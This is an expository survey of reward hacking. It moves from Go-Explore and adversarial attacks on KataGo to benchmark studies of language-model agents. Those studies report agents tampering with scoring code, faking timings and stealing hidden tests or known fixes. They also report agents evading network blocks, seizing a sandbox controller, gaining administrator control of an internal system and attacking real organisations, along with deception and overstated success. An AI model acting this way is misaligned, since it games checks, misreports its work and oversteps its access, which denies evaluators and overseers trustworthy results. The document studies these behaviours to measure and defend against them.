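Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, keys and traps, became a standard test of exploration because a player must take many correct actions between rewards. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In the earlier example of 20 actions with four options each, an agent that can return to its position after the tenth action needs about two million attempts instead of a trillion.

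Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million points and exposed a bug that no previous algorithm had come close to triggering. The game's score counter rolls over at a million, and the standard software for Atari research recorded this as a loss of a million points. Until the researchers patched the software, any policy that passed a million would have received a huge penalty, and training would have steered it away from the actions that got it there. Training reinforces an exploit only if the policy reaches it and the reward registers it correctly.

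One version of Go-Explore also learned to sacrifice lives. Dying didn't reduce the score, so the agent exploited it as a quick way past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room. But another bug in the Atari software stopped players on their last life from moving to the next level, so the agent often got stuck in the treasure room at the end of a level and missed much larger rewards. The researchers dealt with this by ending the game at the first death.

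### A blind spot in Go

The version of KataGo that researchers attacked in 2022 had learned from about 57 million games against itself. This kind of training, *self-play*, can remove weaknesses. If one side stumbles on a flaw, it wins, training reinforces the attack, and the other side has to learn a defence. Some idealised forms of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows that KataGo's strategy was still far from unexploitable.

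The attackers in that study trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer Go scoring rules. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search, and the training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and trained again.

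The new attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. At 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo, but 14% as much computing power, because the later games were against KataGo with deep search.

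Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its trick without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur, though the original paper calls him a Go expert. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The program that discovered it plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

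In December 2022, KataGo's developers began defending against the attack by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps. After more training, the attacker won again. Tseng and colleagues later attacked newer versions of KataGo, a version they had hardened themselves over nine rounds, and a new Go program built on a different type of neural network. The table shows the ring attacks' results in both studies.

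| Program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

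The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rates don't show a trend over time. They do show that no defence removed the weakness. But the defences helped. The attacker that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at a moderate search setting won only 4% when that version searched 4,096 steps. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to counter them.

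### Did KataGo fail to search or fail to generalise?

If KataGo's training games never included the dangerous positions, it failed to search, and more varied games should help. If the games did include those positions or similar ones, and KataGo learned the wrong thing from them, it failed to generalise.

A group of stones in Go stays on the board as long as it has at least one *liberty*, an empty point next to it. In comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu said he suspects that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circle round and count the same liberties several times, so a group that is about to die looks safe. Editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement.

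A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings of the dangerous kind occur in under 0.1% of games, too rarely for the harder method to be worth learning. When a few tenths of a percent of the training games started from positions with these rings, KataGo's evaluation of many of them changed greatly within two months. This is good evidence that lack of exposure caused much of the problem. Self-play probably made it worse, because both sides used the same network. The side that could have captured a ring would also have evaluated it as safe, and so would have been less likely to attack it.

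Wu also blamed KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by building a strong Go program with a transformer, which doesn't have that restriction, and it also lost to a ring attack. They think self-play is a likelier cause, since an opponent that plays in exactly the same way may discourage exploration.

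But too little exposure can't be the whole explanation. In each of the nine rounds of hardening, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an attacker that built rings, and it still lost to slight variants that people handle easily. Wu pointed out in a comment on a later post, *Beyond the Board*, that self-play explores the huge variety of ordinary fights fairly well, but that KataGo's skill at those fights does not carry over to rings. It would need to see far more kinds of ring than a person does.

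Another attack on KataGo is closer to a pure failure to generalise. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps. According to Wu, the shape it uses is reasonably common in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters. In these positions, KataGo's network makes the same predictions whichever version of the rule is in force. KataGo had seen the shape often enough to learn a response that is nearly always right, but it had not learned the exception.

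KataGo therefore seems to have developed the ring weakness because it failed to search, and to have kept it because it failed to generalise. Extra computing power during play did little to fix either failure, because KataGo uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions.

### Language models start with some knowledge

A game-playing agent that begins with random moves has to find everything by accident. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of code when reinforcement learning starts, including code for running tests and downloading files, so it may already occasionally write long commands that random typing would never produce. It can also reason its way to an exploit within one attempt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints notes that OpenAI models wrote to themselves during training, such as "We can circumvent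 verify to always return true."

Alibaba's Qwen team saw models find new exploits during a training run. The team trained agents to fix real bugs in public software, starting from each project as it stood before the fix, and rewarded an agent if its version passed the tests. An agent could look up the answer, because the published fix was still on GitHub, which hosts the projects, and copies of a project can contain its later history. The team knew about this risk, so it removed the links to GitHub and the labels that pointed to later versions.

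According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), many new exploits emerged in the later stages of training. Agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, download a fresh copy, or fetch the history with other tools. The report links these late exploits to the model's growing ability. They may also have emerged late partly because any rare strategy becomes more common only slowly at first, as the update formula predicts.

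Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked any command that contained both a project's address and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". It also told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading agents' attempts, the team reported that this had effectively ended the reward hacking. The block would not necessarily stop an agent from using a package installer to download a later release of the same program, which would often contain the fix. A programmer might well think of this workaround, but if the team's reading was thorough, the agents either did not think of it or did not use it.

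OpenAI had a more serious case in 2026. By Rogero's account, models in training spent over two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They used it to pass messages to each other and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models had found a new way to send messages through the same system. Because training continued while the exploit was working, the training may have reinforced the behaviour.

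These individual cases don't show how much reinforcement learning changes a model's use of exploits in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using eight tests, each with its own loophole. In one test, a model has to answer a list of questions, but the file for one question is empty. The checking program looks only at the format of the answers, so a model that invents an answer passes.

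The later model in each pair used the loopholes 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% on the coding tests and 43% on the others. Most of the loopholes take little skill to use, so the increase may come more from models noticing them, or being willing to use them, than from an ability to reach them. Ability did matter in some tests, such as the one with the empty file, where the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough to cheat. The later models also mentioned more often that they could score well without doing the task, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that the earlier models may have had the same thought without writing it down.

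*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, has been cited as evidence that training on some exploits can lead a model to worse ones. In that study, a model reportedly tampered with its own reward in 45 of 32,768 samples, or about one in 730. A safety test can miss an exploit that is still common enough for training to reinforce. A test with 100 samples would miss behaviour this rare 87% of the time, but a training run that drew 32,768 samples and rewarded the tampering would have about 45 successes to reinforce.

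In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in its production training environments, the researchers gave the models knowledge of the hacks beforehand, so the study cannot show whether the models would have found them unaided. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack sharply increased other bad behaviour, including deception and the sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

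### Does training widen or narrow the search?

In the simple model of training at the start of this section, an exploit that turns up early tends to crowd out the others. Suppose exploit A has a probability of 1% and exploit B 0.1%, both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns nothing. The policy's preference for A then grows ten times as fast as its preference for B. Once A accounts for nearly all attempts, the average reward is close to 1, so B's reward is barely above average and training barely reinforces it. The policy may never use B, although B works just as well. Practical algorithms often include some incentive to keep exploring, which weakens this effect.

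The Go attackers fit this pattern. Wu argues that an attacker tends to find one or two of KataGo's many flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and that once it is winning, training does little to push it toward others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed that runs with the same settings often ended with very different scores, which suggests that the scores depend a good deal on early luck. Several separate runs may therefore reveal more exploits than one longer run.

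Other exploits also appear when researchers block the one a system uses most. The Go researchers found the ring attack only after blocking the passing trick, and the Qwen team saw its agents' attempts to reach GitHub only after removing the easier route. In the formula, blocking A lowers the average reward, so training can reinforce B again.

Training can also widen the search by letting each attempt go further. With the Qwen team's block in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training. An agent that can work productively for that long can reach loopholes that take many steps to set up. The increases that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured do not show which effect is stronger, because each of their tests counts how often a model uses one kind of loophole, not how many kinds it can find.

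## What do language-model agents find when no one asks them to look?

METR gives agents programming and AI-research tasks to see how much they can do alone. The scores do not feed back into the model's training, so cheating is not rewarded. Even so, in June 2025 METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described agents that raised their scores by tampering with the scoring code or taking answers from it. The report is an early and detailed account of language-model agents searching for exploits without being asked. METR had tested the tasks on people and other agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating, so its testers had presumably not foreseen the remaining loopholes.

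Most of the examples come from o3. In one task, it had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code computed the right answer, then ran and timed o3's program and compared the results. o3's program searched the functions then running, found the answer the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 returned an object that counts as equal to anything. In a third, where it had to build a system to solve programming-contest problems, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reports success. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

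o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, which puts the rate there at roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that it mattered that agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring function, which makes a loophole easier to find and may also put the idea in the agent's head. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with a different scaffold.

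METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, its staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, scores stop at 1, so a cheating run doesn't stand out, and METR had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for people to check. To compare the methods, METR used both on one set of runs by an older Claude model. The score method found three cases and the monitoring model found four, with two cases found by both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is six cases (3 × 4 / 2), of which the two methods together found five. The counts are tiny, and the estimate is probably too low, because both methods are likely to miss a discreet hack that earns a middling score.

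Looking only at high scores also misses failed attempts to hack. In three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed hacking, METR then read every run and found far more cases, because many attempts had failed. It didn't publish a count of the failures. Some had no chance of working. In the contest-problem task, agents often wrote code to read answers they assumed were stored in their files, but the files contained no answers.

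METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for higher scores. It knew of only one person who had used an exploit like o3's, though a few had started their timers late. These people were hardly looking for exploits, so their results can't show whether o3 found the exploits a person would have found by looking.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tested several versions of the prompt for one task, running each 20 times. In the results Rogero reprints, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating when told to stop work if a test was flawed and explain the flaw. That instruction gave GPT-5 an alternative to cheating, which METR's instructions did not give o3.

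### Higher rates in 2026

In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Adamczewski, Owen and Rein, an agent has to write a program that does exactly what an existing program does, matching its output on hundreds or thousands of tests. METR, which helped develop the benchmark, reported that on an early version Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 "attempted to reward hack in ~80% of attempts" (quoted in Rogero), trying various elaborate methods to steal the grading material from the testing software. This figure doesn't measure how often the theft worked.

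The research group Epoch AI describes two defences in the released version. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so a submission can't call it. Agents also see only about two thirds of the tests, so a table of stored answers fails on the rest.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

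METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400). That interval is so wide partly because METR had classed every attempt at several long tasks as cheating, so excluding those attempts left no data for those tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

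Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real bugs that developers have since fixed in public software. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), had an auditing model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without showing it which runs had passed. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history. The benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can repair the bug itself, though a programmer at work might reasonably look up the fix.

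Jain then removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

An earlier review found much less cheating. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of a search of old test transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case. The search found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and in about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified, another bug-fixing benchmark. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability.

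These figures are lower bounds, and they leave out failed attempts. Some of the cheats were crude. CAISI describes a task in which GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but instead flooded it with random data until the server stopped responding. Agents also found loopholes that the testers had created and overlooked, including a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

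For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used a monitoring model to read runs on hacking tasks with stated rules, and counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat, although no prompt suggested it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

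Most of this evidence comes from tests. For ordinary use, Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found many cases of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions had a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### What sets off a search

Difficult tasks can prompt agents to look for exploits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave agents hard, unfamiliar programming problems in an environment secured against leaks. Nearly every model still tried to get the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change the constraints of their tasks, especially in the harder versions. AISI once misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used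 it to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Cursor's figures suggest that an agent will also use an exploit it doesn't need. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if it retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, about 55% of all its runs passed by retrieval. But its score fell by only 14 points in a stricter setup that closed off the answers. If that setup blocked all retrieval and didn't lower the score in any other way, Opus 4.8 could have solved about three quarters of the tasks it passed by retrieval on its own. It may not have predicted this, and looking up a fix usually takes less work than working one out.

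A clue can also start a search. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using the program installed on its machine, but the bug did not appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Jain also saw more hacking attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise finds that difficulty is only part of the explanation. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents with open internet access acted outside their task and targeted real people and organisations. In some of these runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe its task had no legitimate solution, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted outside its task.

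### How a search unfolds

If an easy route is closed, agents often try a more specialised one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, agents searched the project's history for the published fix, tried to recover deleted material from the storage behind that history, and searched the entire file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. The models differed in how often they escalated and how far they went.

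Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) traced such searches in more detail in *BenchShield*. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks, and three annotators independently reviewed each selected run. They found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%), with 419 separate episodes in total. The collection is more useful for showing what happens once a search begins than for estimating how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected the runs and included some in which testers had deliberately elicited an exploit.

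Agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success 76% of the way through, although agents began looking around much earlier. In 110 of the 419 episodes, the agent chained flaws together, getting in through one and reaching the score through another. Most often, it gained control of a file that the checker trusted, then either forged the score or made the check break in a way that counted as a pass.

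One agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. It tried to tamper with some stored build files, gave up, and then switched on a debugging option that skips the core of the check. It submitted an invalid proof. The scoring system was isolated from the agent and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the rebuild included the debugging option, so the invalid proof received full marks. Another agent had to write a program that makes a simulated robot walk and jump. Its program also rewrote the robot's description so that the body weighed almost nothing, which lets nearly any movement pass the physics checks.

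The search that went furthest was by an agent working on a planning puzzle from the game Civilization VI. It tried to open the folder with the reference solution, but the system refused. It then listed what was running on its machine and found that the program managing its sandbox accepted commands without a password. After uploading a harmless file as a test, it had the program place its answer in a folder the agent had no permission to write to. The checker rejected the answer. The missing password was a flaw in the shared test infrastructure, so no one could have found it by reading the benchmark's task files.

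### Attempts on flaws that did not exist

For each episode, Zheng and colleagues recorded the flaw that made the attempt possible. They could not assign 43% of the cases to any type on their list. In roughly half of these, the agent relied on a feature of its workspace that the checker ignored, such as a file that the agent could change but that did not affect the score. If the 43% refers to episodes, about 90 of the 419 attempts, or a fifth, aimed at a flaw that the checker did not have. The annotators could tell only because records of the scoring had survived, so the true number may be higher.

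In about another fifth of the unclassified cases, the agents exploited a real flaw that was missing from the researchers' list. The checker loaded each agent's submission in a format that can contain commands, so the agent could run its own code during scoring.

CAISI also found that attempts to cheat failed much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, where the agent has to recover a secret string, all 14 models tried at least once to guess it from hints in the task description. Some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, some agents weakened the protections in their local copy of the target's source code, presumably hoping to change the real server, but these edits could not affect it. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited tests, but the scoring system restores those tests before grading.

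Rogero reports a similar imbalance from Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* covers GSO, a benchmark of making code run faster, and classes 30% of an average model's solutions as hacks. The benchmark's correctness tests caught many of them.

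We would expect these failures from agents that try familiar tricks without knowing how the checker works. *Coding or Cheating?* attributes the behaviour to a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked the answers, and that they still try where nothing leaks. This can't explain every case, because the agent that took over its sandbox's control program had investigated that particular system. But agents usually lose very little when an attempt fails, so they have little reason to check whether a loophole is real before trying it.

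### Do more capable models hack more?

Studies that compare stronger and weaker models disagree, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Measure of hacking | Result with more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on tasks that no correct program can pass | Generally more, except among Claude models |
| Jain | Points lost when the known fix is out of reach | More among Claude models, but not among GPT models |
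| *SpecBench* | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Less |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat | No clear trend |

Jain's trend is steep among Claude models. On a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, the stricter setup lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1, all at their highest effort setting. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. Composer 2.5 lost more on SWE-bench Pro than Opus 4.8 did, though it was the weaker model in both setups. The size of the loss seems to depend at least as much on a model's developer as on its ability.

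*SpecBench* provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but models that ranked lower on a general-knowledge exam failed many more of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Giving agents more rounds of improvement did not reliably shrink it.

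Some of the gap came from deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But careless engineering also widens the gap, so the trend is better evidence that stronger models are better programmers than it is evidence that they use fewer exploits.

In AISI's study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs per model, chance could explain these differences. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, as well as on ability.

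Greater ability can raise or lower the rate. A stronger model gets stuck less often, so it needs an exploit less often, but when it does look for one, it is more likely to find one that works. Zhong and colleagues' tasks remove the first effect, because no model can pass them honestly. AISI counts failed and successful attempts alike, so its figure mostly leaves out the second effect.

A low exploit rate on one benchmark also doesn't reliably predict a low rate on another. Thaman recorded no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, but the next version, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on early MirrorCode tasks. Using planted exploits, Roth and colleagues likewise found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its hacking in another.

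*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for some later models. Agents were improving a language model by further training, and a judging model checked the records of their runs for rule breaches, such as training on test questions. A run with k breaches scores 1/(1 + k), so a run with any breach scores at most 0.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 over 12 runs, which corresponds to a single breach. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.88 over 12 runs, so at most three runs contained a breach. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.83 over 12 runs, so at most four did, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 over ten runs, so at most two did. These samples are too small to rank the models.

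### Loopholes that no agent used

These rates measure the share of runs in which an agent tried an exploit, not the share of available loopholes it found (its recall). GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on every attempt at a task and still overlooked an easier way to cheat.

In a few results, some agents used loopholes that others did not. On some CVE-Bench tasks, several models found a way around the intended vulnerability and others did not. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One run downloaded the hidden answers from the benchmark's public website and rearranged them into the required format. Another run did the work from the records provided, and both received full marks.

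The honest agent may never have thought of looking for the answers online, or it may have thought of it and declined. Often the transcript doesn't show which. AISI found that when models cheated, they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so a model's not mentioning a loophole is weak evidence that it never noticed it.

Most of the exploits agents used were close to the scoring process. Zheng and colleagues worked out which exploits various precautions would have prevented. For four of their seven kinds of flaw, running the checker in a separate environment would have closed the routes agents used in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Blocking the network would have closed only about 2%. Agents may have looked mainly around the checker, or most of the flaws may have been there. To tell which, researchers would need to know about the loopholes agents didn't use.

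## How often do they leave a known loophole unused?

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 text games with planted exploits. Each attempt was a series of three games, and using the exploit once in any of them counted. Averaged over four kinds of exploit, the models used the exploit in 17.2% of attempts, so they left it unused in about five out of six.

Two of the exploits, a file with the solution and a bug in the game's code, were in single-player games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug filled out any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, the bug let the player put a large disk on a smaller one.

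The other two were in two-player games, such as Battleship and haggling over a used car. The first was a file containing both players' private instructions. The second was a file whose contents the game showed to the opponent every turn, so an agent could use it to send the opponent false messages. The table gives the rates for five of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Read the answer file | Used the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Sent the opponent false messages | Average |
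|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% | 17.2% |

A model's average across loopholes is a poor predictor of how often it uses any one of them. Gemini used the bugs less often than any other model but sent false messages far more often. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, because each model had only 25 attempts at the bugs, so a single attempt changes its rate by four percentage points.

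Using an exploit also didn't always help. Agents that read the answer file won more often, but agents gained little from some of the bugs, either because those bugs were hard to turn into a win or because the agents didn't work out how.

### One answer file in six hiding places

Agents were told in the prompt that they could use the file system without using up a turn, so they lost almost nothing by looking around. To test how much the hiding place mattered, Roth and colleagues had five models play Wordle with the answer file at six levels of concealment, 30 times at each level.

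At level 0, the prompt said where the file was. At level 1, the file was in the agent's home folder among some decoys, so the agent could find it by listing the folder. The file was one folder further down at level 2 and two folders down at level 3, with decoys at every step. Level 4 had many more decoy files and folders. At level 5, the researchers also encrypted the answer and put the key in a separate folder. The agents had a decryption tool at every level.

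Use of the file fell steadily as the researchers buried it deeper. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it every time at level 0 but never in 150 attempts across levels 1 to 5, so each model's average rate at those levels is probably below 2%.

These two models may have been willing to cheat but failed to look for the file. They could also have taken a prompt that gives the file's location as permission to open it. A model might then read the file at level 0 and leave it alone at level 1, even after seeing it in the folder. Ruling this out would require checking whether the agent listed the folder in each game.

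The main benchmark put the answer file at level 2. Its 13% average for reading the file would presumably have been higher at level 0 and lower at level 5.

The researchers made the games harder by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raising the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most models then used exploits more often, although the exploits hadn't changed. An agent that leaves a loophole unused in an easy game may therefore use it when it is losing.

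In another experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before first opening the answer file, but after that they almost always opened it again. A simple explanation is that finding the file is the hard part, and an agent that remembers where it is does not have to search again. This is simpler than the explanation from Roth and colleagues, who call hacking "addictive". A test that stops after one game will therefore miss exploits that the same agent would have found by the fifth.

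### Shortcuts in the data

Agents used planted shortcuts much more often in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked seven agents to write programs that make predictions from tables of data. Each agent had training data and a public test, and its job was to get the best score on that test. The researchers then scored each program on a hidden test where the shortcut did not work.

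In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + bₑ + noise.

Here x is the row's 50 measurements, β is a fixed set of weights, and bₑ is an offset that differs between entities and is independent of x. The first term accounts for about 40% of the variation in y, the offset for another 40% and the noise for 20%. A program that learns only β leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. But every entity in the public test also has four rows in the training data, so a program can look up those rows, subtract β's prediction from each y value, and average the remainders to estimate the offset. Adding that estimate to its prediction leaves about 25% unexplained. The lookup fails on the hidden test, where all the entities are new.

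In the second task, each row of the public test has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so the only way to score reliably above 50% is to fit the program to the public test's answers.

Two language models judged 1,258 runs and, on average, classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with entities, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the task with coin flips. The rate ranged across agents from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

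Kimi's low rate mostly reflects how little work it did. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its rate in the rest was 46.8%. It is unclear whether Kimi gave up in the empty runs or the service hosting the model returned broken replies, but neither would show that it resisted the shortcut. In a follow-up, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to note whether each experiment was valid. Kimi recorded experiments in all 17 of its runs, and 12 of them were reward hacking, compared with five in the matching runs without the request.

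The gap between 57% and the 17% in the text games doesn't mean that these agents were three times as good at finding loopholes. In the games, an agent had to leave the task and search a file system or read the source code, while the shortcut in the prediction tasks was in the data the agent already had to use. A standard method that predicts each row from the most similar known rows will exploit the near-copies whether or not the agent has noticed them.

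The label "reward hacking" is also debatable for some of these runs. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers should use what it knows about each of them. In half of the runs, the prompt did not warn against such shortcuts, and an agent told only to get the lowest error had no particular reason to expect a test with new entities.

### Longer and harder tasks

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like technical jobs, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a large log. Thaman set up the tasks as public benchmarks often are, with grading scripts and other helpful files within the agent's reach, and did not plant flaws in them. In one task, an agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. Instead, o3 found the grader's index of those records and copied them from it in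 two steps.

The models used such exploits in between 0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, used them in only 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek refined V3 mainly by having it imitate examples, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks (78% and 81%), so general competence explains little of the gap. R1-Zero may have searched more widely for exploits, or it may have been more willing to use exploits that both models noticed.

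Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into chains, in which each task needs the results of the one before. The share of chains with at least one exploit rose modestly up to four tasks, jumped at five and then levelled off. If every task carried the same chance q of an exploit, that share would instead rise smoothly with the number of tasks n, as 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Thaman points out that agents can check their own work in the first four tasks, while the fifth is the first that the grader scores on data they cannot see. This is a plausible explanation for the jump, but the evidence is thin, because the average rate of 8.1% at five tasks amounts to only about five chains out of 65 (13 models with five chains each).

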